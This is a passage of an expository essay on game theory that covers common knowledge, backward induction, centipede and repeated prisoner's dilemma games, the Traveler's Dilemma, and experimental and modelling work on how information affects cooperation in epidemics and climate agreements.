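### When everyone measures for themselves

Small private errors in observing payoffs can have a similar effect. In a global game, the payoffs vary and each player observes them with a slight error. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that, in games with two players and two actions, repeatedly deleting dominated choices leaves only the risk-dominant choice as the errors shrink.

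Suppose the value of a jointly caught stag varies from day to day, and each hunter makes a slightly inaccurate private estimate of it. A hare is still worth 3. A hunter whose estimate is below 3 chases hares. A hunter whose estimate is just above 3 thinks the other's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, and so sees roughly an even chance of hunting the stag alone. At those odds, the stag would have to be worth 6 to match a hare, so this hunter chases hares too. The same reasoning applies to a hunter with a slightly higher estimate, and so on up to an estimate of 6. If the stag is worth 4, both hunters therefore chase hares, however small the errors in their estimates.

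The cut-off is the value at which a player is indifferent between the two actions if they think the other player is equally likely to choose either. In an investment game like Awaya and Krishna's, where investing pays *θ* if both players invest and *θ* − 1 if only one does, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Global Games* puts the cut-off at *θ* = ½.

If the hunters couldn't measure the stag and it was common knowledge that its average value was 4, hunting it together would still be an equilibrium. Giving each hunter a better instrument would remove that equilibrium. A single measurement announced to both would preserve it on any day when the stag was worth more than 3. For players who want to coordinate, learning something together can matter more than learning it accurately.

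### People who act on shared knowledge

Real people rarely carry a chain of reasoning this far. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) used a game to test how far people do carry it. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own arrival time. They want to have coffee together in the canteen, but only if both arrive before 9:00. Otherwise, both should go to their offices.

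Someone who arrives at 8:50 knows that there is time for coffee, but the colleague may be arriving at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are early, but the colleague may be arriving at 8:50 and worrying that the other will arrive at 9:00. Each earlier arrival time adds one more level of knowledge about what the other knows, but no arrival is early enough to make it common knowledge that both have time. The only rule that never separates the colleagues is that both always go to the office.

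The main experiment had 680 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant started with a bonus of $10 and played up to ten rounds. Meeting in the canteen cost them as little as a cent, and meeting in the offices cost twice as much. Ending up in different places could cost up to $9.21, depending on how certain they had said they were. Two players who always chose the offices with full confidence would each have kept $9.80. The average participant kept $2.36, and only 46 of the 340 pairs had money left after ten rounds.

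Nearly everyone went to the canteen when they arrived early. About 90 per cent still did so at 8:40, and about half at 8:50. When one colleague arrived at 8:50, the pair ended up in different places almost half the time. Participants learned little from their losses. Those who had been separated from their colleague chose the canteen slightly less often afterwards, but this only moved the failures to earlier arrival times. Another 122 students at a Danish technical university played thirty rounds for imaginary money and kept about a quarter of it.

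Participants were asked afterwards what time it would be safe to go to the canteen if they could agree on one beforehand. Fewer than 4 per cent said there was no such time. When asked about someone arriving at 8:10, 89 per cent said it was common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00. Bolander and colleagues concede that some participants may have meant "common knowledge" in its everyday sense. The answers about a safe time don't have that problem, and they suggest that people stop after one or two layers, possibly three, and treat that as good enough.

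The participants who lost may still have chosen well given what the others were doing. If a player arrived at 8:40, their colleague was equally likely to arrive at 8:30 or 8:50. Players who arrived at 8:30 almost always went to the canteen, and those who arrived at 8:50 went half the time, so the canteen was the right guess about three times in four. Anyone who worked out the office rule and followed it alone would have missed their colleague on most mornings. Participants needed to know the rule and be sure that the other player would follow it, but they couldn't talk to each other during the experiment.

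The canteen game also differs from Rubinstein's, in which someone who plays safe loses nothing if the other takes a risk. In the canteen game both colleagues lose when they are separated, so going to the office is safer than going to the canteen only if the other goes to the office too. Bolander and colleagues show that the only other candidate for the best strategy is always going to the canteen before 9:00, but that it is much worse with these payoffs because it separates the pair one time in six.

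People who stop after a layer or two would do well in the electronic mail game. Suppose Ada and Ben each take the risk as soon as they have received one message. On a special day, they fail to match only if Ben's first confirmation gets lost, which happens about one time in a hundred. They then average 9.8 and 9.6 on such days, whereas perfectly rational players would get nothing.

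## Learning that the other player is rational, or when the game will end

Two people who play a prisoner's dilemma a set number of times can fail to cooperate because they have common knowledge, unlike the rational players in the electronic mail game, who fail to cooperate because they lack it.

Suppose Ada and Ben play ten rounds. Cooperating means choosing the action that both would be better off choosing, and defecting means choosing the dominant one. In each round, a player gets 5 for defecting while the other cooperates, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating alone. If they cooperate throughout, each gets 30. But nothing follows the tenth round, so both defect in it, as they would in a single game. In the ninth round, each knows that the other will defect in the tenth whatever happens now, so neither has a reason to cooperate and both defect again. The same reasoning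 applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first, so both defect in all ten rounds and get 10 each.

Game theorists call this backward induction. It needs more than the dominance argument for a single round, because always defecting is not a dominant strategy over all ten rounds. If Ben starts by cooperating and then copies Ada's last move, she gets 14 by always defecting, but 32 by cooperating nine times and defecting once at the end. Her best plan therefore depends on what she expects him to do. To defect in the tenth round, she only has to be rational. To conclude that she should defect in the ninth, she must also know that Ben is rational, and for the eighth, she must also know that he knows she is. Bruttel and colleagues point out that each extra round requires another layer of such knowledge.

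### Aumann's theorem

In 1995 Robert Aumann proved a general result for games in which players take turns: if everyone's rationality is common knowledge at the start, the players follow backward induction. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) sets out the assumptions. The game must end after a finite number of moves, everyone must see all earlier moves, and whenever the paths to two outcomes split at a player's turn, that player must prefer one outcome to the other. A player counts as rational if, at each of their turns, including those that play will never reach, they know of no other plan that would give them more from there on.

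The theorem doesn't strictly cover the ten-round game, because Ada and Ben move simultaneously in each round. Its usual illustration is the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue. This is a short version of the one in Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*:

| Turn | Who decides | Ada's payoff if the game stops here | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
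| 1 | Ada | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Ben | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Ada | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Ben | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody stops | | 6 | 5 |

Ben would stop at turn 4, to get 6 instead of 5. Ada would therefore stop at turn 3, to get 4 instead of 3. Ben would stop at turn 2 for the same reason, so Ada stops at turn 1. Ada gets 2 and Ben gets 1, when they could have had 6 and 5.

### A partner who might be a copier

In experiments, people who play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly often cooperate for a while. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that rational and selfish players would do so too, if one of them had a slight doubt about the other. The doubt is that the other might be a copier, who cooperates in the first round and then repeats the partner's last move. (This strategy is better known as tit for tat.)

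Suppose the game has two rounds, and Ben is either a copier or someone who always defects. Ada will defect in the second round either way, so she only has to decide what to do in the first.

| | Ben is a copier | Ben always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada cooperates, then defects** | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| **Ada defects twice** | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

If she cooperates first, she gains 2 against a copier and loses 1 against a defector. Cooperating first is therefore better for her on average if the chance of a copier is above one third.

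A selfish Ben has no reason to imitate a copier in a two-round game, since Ada will defect in the last round whatever he does, but he may have one in a three-round game. Suppose Ada thinks he is 70 per cent likely to be a copier, and plans to cooperate until the last round unless he defects first. A selfish Ben who cooperates once and then defects gets 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. If he defects in the first round, he reveals that he is selfish and gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. So he imitates the copier in the first round. Ada gets 11 against a real copier and 4 against a selfish Ben. Her plan gives her 8.9 on average, and no other plan gives her more.

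Suppose a free and reliable test shows both of them which kind of player Ben is. If he is a copier, their payoffs stay the same. If he is selfish, they defect in all three rounds and get 3 each, whereas without the test Ada would have got 4 and Ben 9. The test therefore lowers Ada's expected payoff to 8.6. She would gain from the test if she could take it in secret. If it showed that Ben was selfish, she could defect in the first round while he was still cooperating, and end up with 7.

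The effect is much larger in long games. A copier never defects against someone who has just cooperated, so a selfish Ben who did so even once would make his selfishness common knowledge. He would gain 2 immediately and lose 2 in every later round. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and on the initial probability *q* of a copier but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs used here, and ignoring any equilibrium that is worse for the players than another one, nobody defects while more than 3 + 6/*q* rounds remain. If *q* is 10 per cent, this comes to 63 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds both players cooperate for at least the first 937. They probably cooperate for longer, because the limit is loose. Even if Ben were certain to be a copier, the formula would allow defections in the last nine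 rounds, although Ada would defect only in the last one.

Ada and Ben can keep cooperating even after Ada privately learns that Ben is selfish, provided he isn't sure that she knows. He goes on imitating a copier in the hope of deceiving her, and she acts as if he had succeeded because she benefits too. Kreps and colleagues show that the same happens if Ben knows that she knows, provided she isn't sure that he does, and they add that the same reasoning extends to further levels of knowledge without end. A public announcement that Ben is selfish removes all these doubts at once, and both players then defect in every remaining round.

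Some doubts about the other player aren't enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose Ada's selfishness is common knowledge, and her only doubt is that Ben may prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting her. Even if he does, he expects her to defect in the last round and doesn't want to cooperate alone, so he defects too. The same backward reasoning as before then leads both to defect in every round. If each suspects the other of preferring mutual cooperation, cooperation becomes possible again, but only if each also expects the other to cooperate.

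Andreoni and Miller tested the model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well. But in *Epistemic Experiments*, Healy (2024) cites later experiments by Kagel and McGee and by Cox and colleagues as refuting it.

### Doubt about when the game will end

Backward induction also requires both players to know which round is last. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* notes that if the players know the number of rounds, they defect in every round in every Nash equilibrium. The published version of the paper, Neyman's *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999), proves that an extremely small gap in this knowledge is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium, even between rational, selfish players.

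In Neyman's model, the players always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin, and the number hardly varies. With probability 1 − *ε* they know it exactly, know that they both know it, and so on, for a number of layers equal to *ε* times the number of rounds. If *ε* is 1 per cent and there are 1,000 rounds, there are ten layers. Each layer extends the unravelling back by about one round, so ten layers force the players to defect only near the end. The theorem shows that cooperation can be stable under these conditions, but not that players will arrive at it, because defecting throughout is still an equilibrium.

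Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, concludes that cooperation can also last between players who each privately know a deadline by which the game must end, such as partners in a firm that is about to dissolve. This holds even when the two deadlines are so closely correlated that the end is almost common knowledge.

In the experiment by Bruttel and colleagues, players could decline to learn the length of the game, and ignorance did preserve cooperation in the last round. The share of cooperative choices fell from 38 per cent in the next-to-last round to 14 per cent in the last when both players knew the length, but only from 33 to 30 per cent when neither did. Everyone had been told that the game would last between 7 and 17 rounds, so strict backward induction from round 17 would have ruled out cooperation in both groups.

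The uninformed pairs lost this advantage earlier in the game. They cooperated more than the others in the first round, but less from about the fifth onwards, before the game could have ended, though the difference in the middle rounds wasn't statistically significant. In theory, uncertainty about when the game will end can allow players to cooperate, but Bruttel and colleagues suggest that it made real players anxious to defect before their partner did.

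### The Traveler's Dilemma

In 1994 Basu devised a game in which a similar unravelling happens within a single decision. An airline has damaged identical souvenirs belonging to two travellers, Lucy and Pete, and asks each to name their value, in whole dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, it pays each traveller that amount. Otherwise, it pays both the lower claim, plus $2 for the traveller who made it and minus $2 for the other. In an example from Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*, Lucy claims 46 and Pete claims 100, so she gets $48 and he gets $44.

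If Lucy and Pete both claim 100, each gets $100. But if Pete claims 100, Lucy can get $101 by claiming 99. A claim of 100 is never a best response, so a rational traveller doesn't make it. Once both know this, 99 is the highest claim either can expect, and 98 is a better response to 99 than 99 itself. Repeating the argument rules out all 98 claims from 100 down to 3. That leaves 2 as the only rationalizable claim. The only Nash equilibrium is for both travellers to claim 2, which pays them $2 each.

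*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives a smaller version in which two AI agents each supply part of a service that is only as good as its worse part. Each agent cares almost entirely about the service's overall quality, but slightly prefers to supply the worse part. Supplying the lowest possible quality is again the only rationalizable choice.

Scientific American's *Sensible Irrationality* reports that most people make high claims. Science News' *Traveler's Dilemma* reports that even professional game theorists playing for real money did so. Nearly a fifth claimed $100, and two thirds claimed $95 or more. Against such opponents, a claim of $94 pays $96 at least two times in three, while a claim of $2 never pays more than $4.

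Game theorists can follow the argument, so their claims suggest that they didn't expect their opponents to act on it. A little doubt is enough to justify a high claim. Someone who thought the other traveller equally likely to make any of the 99 claims would do best to claim 96 or 97, which would earn about $49 on average, compared with just under $4 for claiming 2.

The size of the penalty matters for the same reason. Backward reasoning leads to a claim of $2 whether the bonus and penalty are $2 or $50. But for the traveller who thinks all claims equally likely, $2 becomes the best claim when the amounts reach $50. Science News reports that people made the predicted claim only when the bonus and penalty were very large. *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, by Becchetti, Basu and Stanca, varied each player's bonus and penalty separately. When both players' amounts changed together, the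 change in a person's own amount accounted for the entire effect on that person's claim. People seem to have thought more about what they could lose than about how the other player's incentives would affect that player's claim.

Uncertainty about the rules can also have a large effect. *Uncertainty in the Traveler's Dilemma* (Bavly, 2012) analyses players who are slightly unsure which claims the airline will accept. The change in the outcome, relative to the size of this uncertainty, grows exponentially with the range of claims. This fits the intuition that the game is more paradoxical when the top claim is 100 than when it is 5.

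### After a surprising move

Basu blames the paradox on the assumption that rationality is common knowledge. In Scientific American's *Game Theory vs. Ordinary Decision Theory*, he notes that players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can make moves that contradict this assumption. If one player cooperates in the first of ten rounds, which the assumption rules out, the other still has to keep playing. Basu compares the assumption to the "universal set" of early set theory, a set containing everything, which mathematicians took for granted until they traced several paradoxes to it. His description of game theory in the same piece, nearly identical to the one in his 2026 column, fits the Traveler's Dilemma well because each player's best claim depends on the other's.

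The centipede game gives a more exact example of this difficulty. If Ada continues at turn 1, Ben has seen something he was certain would not happen, and he may conclude that she tends to continue. Stopping now gives him 4. Continuing gives him 6 if she continues again and 3 if she stops, so he should continue if he thinks she is more than one third likely to do so. But if Ada were rational and foresaw this, she would continue at turn 1 in order to stop at turn 3 and get 4 instead of 2, so her first move does not prove that she is irrational, as it seemed to.

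Healy credits this argument to Philip Reny. Binmore had argued since 1987 that rational players would not necessarily follow backward induction once someone had departed from it. *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* reports a stronger objection, that assuming common knowledge makes the theory of a game inconsistent at some point in the game. The paper argues that backward induction doesn't need this assumption.

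Aumann replied with a proof for the centipede game that doesn't depend on what would happen after a surprise. If rationality is common knowledge, there is a latest turn that play could reach. If that turn isn't the first, another player moves just before it. That player knows that the game will stop at the next turn if it continues now, and would get more by stopping at once. A rational player would therefore stop, and play could not reach the later turn, which is a contradiction. So the latest turn that play could reach must be the first, and Ada stops there.

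Common knowledge of rationality is also a consistent assumption, at least in Aumann's framework. For every game his theorem covers, he could describe a situation where it holds by having everyone follow backward induction and know that everyone does.

Robert Stalnaker nevertheless built a model in which players have common knowledge of rationality, in his sense, and do not follow backward induction. Apt and Simon explain that Joseph Halpern resolved the apparent contradiction by showing how Stalnaker's definition of rationality differs from Aumann's. Aumann judges a player's plan for a turn that play never reaches by what that player knows in the actual situation. Stalnaker judges the plan in the nearest situation in which play does reach that turn, where the player may have a different opinion of the partner.

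Aumann and his critics can therefore both be right. His theorem applies to players who are certain of each other's rationality and never see anything to contradict it, so it tells us little about players who have just been surprised or who were only nearly certain to begin with. Aumann stresses that his result requires absolute certainty, and that even a belief with probability 1 is not enough. In the long game analysed by Kreps and colleagues, a 10 per cent doubt replaced constant defection with hundreds of rounds of cooperation.

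### What people believe when they cooperate

An experimenter can't tell from someone's cooperation alone whether they were generous, misjudged their partner or reasoned badly. Healy asked participants how much they valued each possible pair of payments to themselves and their partner, and what they expected their partner to do. He designed the rewards so that honest answers paid best.

In one of his centipede games, continuing at each turn risked losing $1 for a chance to gain $5. By the fourth time they played, none of the 54 participants stopped in the first three turns, and most pairs continued to the last turn. In about 44 per cent of cases, players preferred to continue even if their partner would stop at the next turn, because continuing would then cost them $1 and give the partner several dollars more. Selfish players also continued, because they correctly expected many partners to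 continue. Unlike selfish players in the model of Kreps and colleagues, they did not need to hide their selfishness.

Healy then raised the stakes so that whoever stopped took almost everything. Only about 9 per cent of cases now showed such generous preferences. In the final round of play, 68 per cent of first movers stopped immediately, and no game went beyond the third turn. Backward induction predicted behaviour well when nearly everyone was selfish and expected others to be. Healy also tested whether an unexpected decision to continue changed people's belief that their partner was rational. The few people he could observe became more confident that their partner was rational, but they were too few to settle the dispute over surprising moves.

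In a prisoner's dilemma played once, with $10 each for mutual cooperation and $5 each for mutual defection, about 30 per cent of players cooperated. Of these 45 people, 24 made the best choice given their own values and beliefs. The other 21 did not, and 18 of them valued the outcomes so that defecting was their dominant action, which means no belief about their partner could have made cooperating their best choice. Concern for the partner's income can't explain their cooperation either, because their valuations already included it.

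Healy concludes that some people value cooperating itself, apart from the payments it leads to. Careless answers may account for some of the 18. But people who chose against their own stated interests in one of his games were no more likely to do so in another, which suggests that the result didn't come from a few careless participants. The questions don't seem to have changed people's choices, since 20 of the 60 people who played without them also cooperated.

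Even so, what people know about a partner can change whether they cooperate. In another version, the second player saw the first player's move before choosing. Everyone who saw their partner defect also defected, while eight of the twelve who saw their partner cooperate chose to cooperate.

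## What experiments, epidemics and climate policy show

Basu and Weibull offer no data. A direct test of their result would need a game in which people who don't know the state help each other out of self-interest. The experimenter would then tell everyone the state for free and compare their earnings with and without that knowledge. Jamison and Karlan's auctions come close, but most of what the informed bidders lost went to the seller. Research on epidemics, repeated games and climate change covers parts of the problem, sometimes with opposite results.

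### Masks and unidentified strains

Basu and Weibull's real-life example is mask-wearing when several strains of a virus are circulating. They give no numbers, but suppose for illustration that three strains are equally likely and that the discomfort of a mask lowers its wearer's payoff by 3.

| | Severe strain | Intermediate strain | Mild strain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for the wearer | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
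| Protection for other people | 11 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Payoff to each if everyone always wears a mask | 18 | 6 | −3 | 7 |
| Payoff to each if everyone knows the strain | 18 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

When nobody can identify the strain, a mask gives its wearer protection worth 4 on average for a discomfort of 3, so everyone wears one and has an expected payoff of 7. Once a laboratory can tell the strains apart, people wear masks only against the severe one, and their expected payoff falls to 6.

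The discovery does some good here as well as harm. People stop wearing masks against the mild strain, which leaves each of them better off by 3. They also stop wearing them against the intermediate strain, where a mask leaves its wearer worse off by 1 on balance but is worth 7 to others, so each person loses 6. If a mask were worth only 4 to others against that strain, the gain and the loss would cancel out. If it were worth 2, people would be better off for knowing the strain, even though they would still give up a precaution that benefits the group. Therefore, when better-informed people drop a useful precaution in an epidemic, it is not necessarily a case of the knowledge curse.

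These people would do better with a cruder test than with either ignorance or full knowledge. If the test showed only whether the strain was mild, people would wear masks whenever it was not, because a mask would then be worth an average of 6 to its wearer. Their expected payoff would be (18 + 6 + 0)/3 = 8.

As in the farmers' case, the harm also depends on what people did before the discovery. If masks gave their wearers protection worth only 2 on average, nobody would wear one against an unknown strain, and identifying the severe strain could only help.

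### Testing and caution

*Testing, Voluntary Social Distancing and the Spread of an Infection* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2020) models a related effect mathematically. People in the model choose how much to socialise, which they enjoy but which exposes them to the virus. Testing identifies some infected people, who are then isolated and pass on the virus less often. More testing would always reduce infections if people socialised the same amount. But it also makes going out safer, so people go out more, and over some range of testing levels, infections rise.

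A simplified example shows how people's response to more testing can outweigh its direct benefit. Suppose the benefit of going out is a tenth of the harm of an infection, so people go out as long as their risk of infection is below 10 per cent. That risk is proportional to the share of people who go out, and more testing lowers the risk.

| Risk if everyone went out | Share who go out | Share infected |
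|---|---|---|
| 20% (no testing) | 50% | 5% |
| 12.5% | 80% | 8% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 2% | 100% | 2% |

Without testing, half the population goes out, which brings the risk to exactly 10 per cent. In the second row, more people go out until the risk is back at 10 per cent, so more people run the same risk. Further testing reduces infections only when everyone is already going out.

But nobody in the second row is worse off than in the first, because those who go out still get a pleasure worth exactly the risk they run. A rise in infections is therefore not enough to show a knowledge curse. Acemoglu and colleagues count the pleasure of socialising and a small cost for each test, and find that a health authority may still do best to leave some of its tests unused. It might test all the most sociable people but none of the others, because the others would go out more if they were tested. If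 the authority can order people to keep their distance, it should use every test it has.

People in this model respond to a safer environment, whereas the mask wearers respond to a fact about the virus. Economists had long studied similar responses, such as drivers who go faster because they have better brakes. The model shows that such a response can be large enough to backfire in an epidemic, but it doesn't measure how people responded to testing in 2020.

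### When behaviour changes the environment

*The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) compares informed and uninformed players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The environment is either rich or poor, and the players' choices influence which it will be in the next round. In the main examples, a player who cooperates loses 1 unit of payoff, and the partner gains 1.8 in the rich state or 1.3 in the poor one. Defecting is dominant within a round in both states. Learning the state therefore only lets players follow strategies that depend on it, whereas in the moon game it reveals that a different action has become dominant.

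Kleshnina and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players who tend to copy whoever earns more. Two of their games differ only in how the poor state ends. In both, the rich state lasts as long as both players cooperate. In the first game, the poor state always ends after one round, while in the second it lasts until at least one player cooperates. In the first game, informed players mostly cooperated and uninformed players mostly defected. In the second, both mostly cooperated, but the uninformed players cooperated more often.

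The difference comes from how long the punishment for cheating lasts. Uninformed players can sustain cooperation with a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, under which a player cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. In the first game, someone who cheats a partner using this rule gets 1.8 and then 0 before cooperation resumes. Cooperating in both rounds would have given only 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the cheat comes out ahead. Informed players can use a harsher rule, under which a cheat gets 1.8, 0, 0 and 0.3, or 2.1 over four rounds, compared with 3.2 for cooperating throughout.

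In the second game, the environment prolongs the punishment. A player who cheats gets 1.8, then 0, then 0.3 for the round of cooperation that restores the rich state. The total, 2.1, is less than the 2.4 from cooperating throughout, so the simple rule works even when players don't know the state. Players who do know it can drift towards variants of the rule that do almost as well at first but sometimes let defectors in.

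To find out which result is more typical, Kleshnina and colleagues examined all 64 games in which the players' choices fully determine the next state. Knowing the state made no difference in 21 of them and raised cooperation in a clear majority of the rest. Ignorance was a sizeable advantage in only two, including the second game above. They also examined 46,656 games in which chance could play a part. Information raised cooperation in most of these, and the harm in the others was often small.

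These counts don't measure how often such games occur in real life. Kleshnina and colleagues also measure the value of information by how much people cooperate rather than by what they earn. But their results suggest that harm from knowing the state is unusual when people deal with each other repeatedly and can respond to past behaviour.

### Not knowing one's place in the queue

Ignorance can in theory sustain cooperation even in a game that people play only once. Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025) tested this idea, which comes from Andrea Gallice and Ignacio Monzón, in *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. Five players decide one after another whether to cooperate, and each sees only the choices of the two players immediately before. Each player then receives a payoff from each of the other four: 500 if both cooperated, 100 if both defected, 600 for defecting against a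 cooperator and 50 for cooperating against a defector.

If the players know their places in the order, backward induction leads all five to defect, and everyone gets 4 × 100 = 400. Now suppose that the third, fourth and fifth players can't tell which of the three they are. One of them sees that two earlier players cooperated, and expects later players to cooperate only if they see no defection. Cooperating then yields 4 × 500 = 2,000. On average, three players have already cooperated, so defecting yields about 3 × 600 + 100 = 1,900. Cooperating is therefore better, and everyone gets 2,000. Telling all five players their places would lower each one's payoff by 1,600, so the theory predicts a knowledge curse.

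Anwar and colleagues had 85 participants at Lancaster University play ten rounds, each in a new group. Participants stated in advance what they would do after every combination of choices they might see. In theory, they should have cooperated after seeing two cooperators and defected after seeing any defection. They cooperated 44 per cent of the time after seeing nobody cooperate, 38.8 per cent after seeing one cooperator and 37.6 per cent after seeing two. (A table in the paper also gives 44.1 per cent for the last case.) The differences weren't statistically significant. About 30 per cent behaved roughly as the theory predicts, and most of the others mainly defected.

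The third, fourth and fifth players never learned their places, so this experiment tests only how players behave without that knowledge. Anwar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vyrastekova and Funaki, with somewhat different rules, that compared players who knew their places with players who didn't. It found widespread defection in both groups and no difference between them. Revealing the order didn't reduce cooperation because defection was already widespread among players who didn't know it.

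### Climate treaties before and after the news

Economists began asking in the 1990s whether climate research could make international cooperation harder. Ulph and Maddison (1997), in *Uncertainty, learning and international environmental policy coordination*, modelled governments that set their own emissions without knowing how much greenhouse gases will harm each country. In such models, learning about the damage can make countries worse off when governments act separately and damage is correlated across countries.

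A treaty doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Kolstad and Ulph (2008) found that the prospect of learning more about climate damage, whether completely or partly, generally lowers the global welfare a treaty can achieve. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, trace this line of work to Na and Shin, who showed in 1998 that a "veil of uncertainty" can help a treaty succeed.

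In a simple example, three countries can each cut their emissions at a cost of 5. Climate change will spare one country, harm another moderately and harm the third badly, but at first nobody knows which.

| | Spared | Moderately harmed | Badly hit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each cut, whoever makes it | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Payoff if all three cut | −5 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Payoff if nobody cuts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

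Suppose the members of a treaty cut their emissions only if each cut is worth more to them together than the 5 it costs. Before the news, a cut is worth an expected 6 to three members combined but only 4 to two. If one of the three left, the other two would stop cutting and the country that left would get 0. All three therefore stay, and each expects a gain of 1.

Once scientists identify the countries at risk, the one that climate change will spare leaves the treaty. A cut is still worth 6 to the remaining two together, but the moderately harmed country would get 2 × 2 − 5 = −1 from two cuts, so it leaves too. The badly hit country won't cut alone, because a cut costs 5 and is worth only 4 to it. The treaty collapses, and each country gets 0 instead of the 1 it expected.

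This resembles the coin toss, in which Ada and Ben would share the prize only if they agreed before seeing the result. But the countries can still undo the harm after learning the result. If all three cut and the badly hit country pays 6 to the one that is spared, each gets 1 and none gains by leaving. Finus and Pintassilgo propose a transfer scheme that reduces the harm from learning and may make learning beneficial. Studies that include differences between real regions and allow such payments reach much more favourable conclusions about learning.

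### Where the disaster begins

Governments also don't know how much warming would trigger a sudden catastrophe, such as the collapse of the polar ice sheets. Laboratory experiments suggest that this uncertainty makes cooperation harder. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students in Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips for €0.10 each and up to ten more for €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. The players announced what they intended to buy, but the announcements weren't binding.

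When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the average group bought 77 chips. Nine of the ten groups had no chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7 per cent chance.

In theory, players in this game benefit greatly from knowing the threshold. If they each buy 15 chips to reach a threshold of 150, they each spend €6 and get back €7.50, a gain of €1.50. Selfish players who know only that the threshold lies between 100 and 200 buy nothing and lose €15 each.

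Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how narrow the range of possible thresholds must be for buying an expensive chip to pay. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of *w* chips, buying one more chip within that range reduces the chance of the loss by 1/*w*, which is worth €15/*w* to the buyer. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05, a net cost of €0.95. Buying it therefore pays only if 15/*w* is at least 0.95, so the range can be no more than 15.8 chips wide. They tested this prediction with 500 students, 100 for each range.

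| Threshold | Value to the buyer of a lower risk, per chip | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 for the last chip needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. The change between the second and third rows is as abrupt as the theory predicts, although players in the last three rows bought more than the predicted zero, many of them because ten of the chips were so cheap. (The results in the first and last rows match those of the 2012 experiment, so they may come from the same groups.)

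Countries that know the threshold for a climate catastrophe may still cross it. In Barrett's *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (2012), treaties easily keep countries on the safe side of a known threshold if the benefits of doing so are high relative to the costs. If the net benefits are lower, treaties typically fail to prevent the catastrophe and achieve only modest emissions cuts.

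In reality, better information about a threshold would arrive after years of uncertainty. Hurlstone, White and Newell simulated this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), an experiment with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90 per cent of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range.

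| What the groups knew | Average total contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $84 to $156 from round 6 | $109 | 38% |
| $108 to $132 from round 6 | $124 | 61% |

The narrow warning significantly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of avoiding the loss rose from 42 to 61 per cent, but this was not statistically significant with only ten groups in each condition. The wide warning had no significant effect on either. By a rough calculation from the averages, players could expect to keep about $11 with no warning, $9 or $10 after the wide warning, $12 after the narrow one and $18 if they knew the threshold from the start. Better information therefore helped less when it came in a warning than when players had it from the start. After the narrow warning, the group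 would have been completely safe if each player had contributed $22 in total, but only two groups in ten gave that much.

### Paying to find the threshold

People usually have to spend money or effort to get such information. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* models this with groups of eight people, who each decide whether to contribute a tenth of what they own. If too few contribute, each member loses everything with a probability called the level of risk. Nobody knows how many contributors the group needs, but anyone can pay to find out. Strategies with high payoffs spread through the population by imitation.

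Contributing is worth the cost only if a person's chance of being the decisive contributor, multiplied by the risk, is greater than one tenth. At a risk of 90 per cent, that chance must be above 11 per cent. Knowing the threshold lets people contribute only when they are likely to be decisive.

The information is therefore never worth more to one person than the contribution itself. Compared with someone who always contributes, an informed person can at most save the contribution when it would do no good. When the information costs a hundredth of what people own, groups reach the threshold more often than they would without it, at nearly every level of risk. When it costs a tenth, as much as contributing, they reach it less often.

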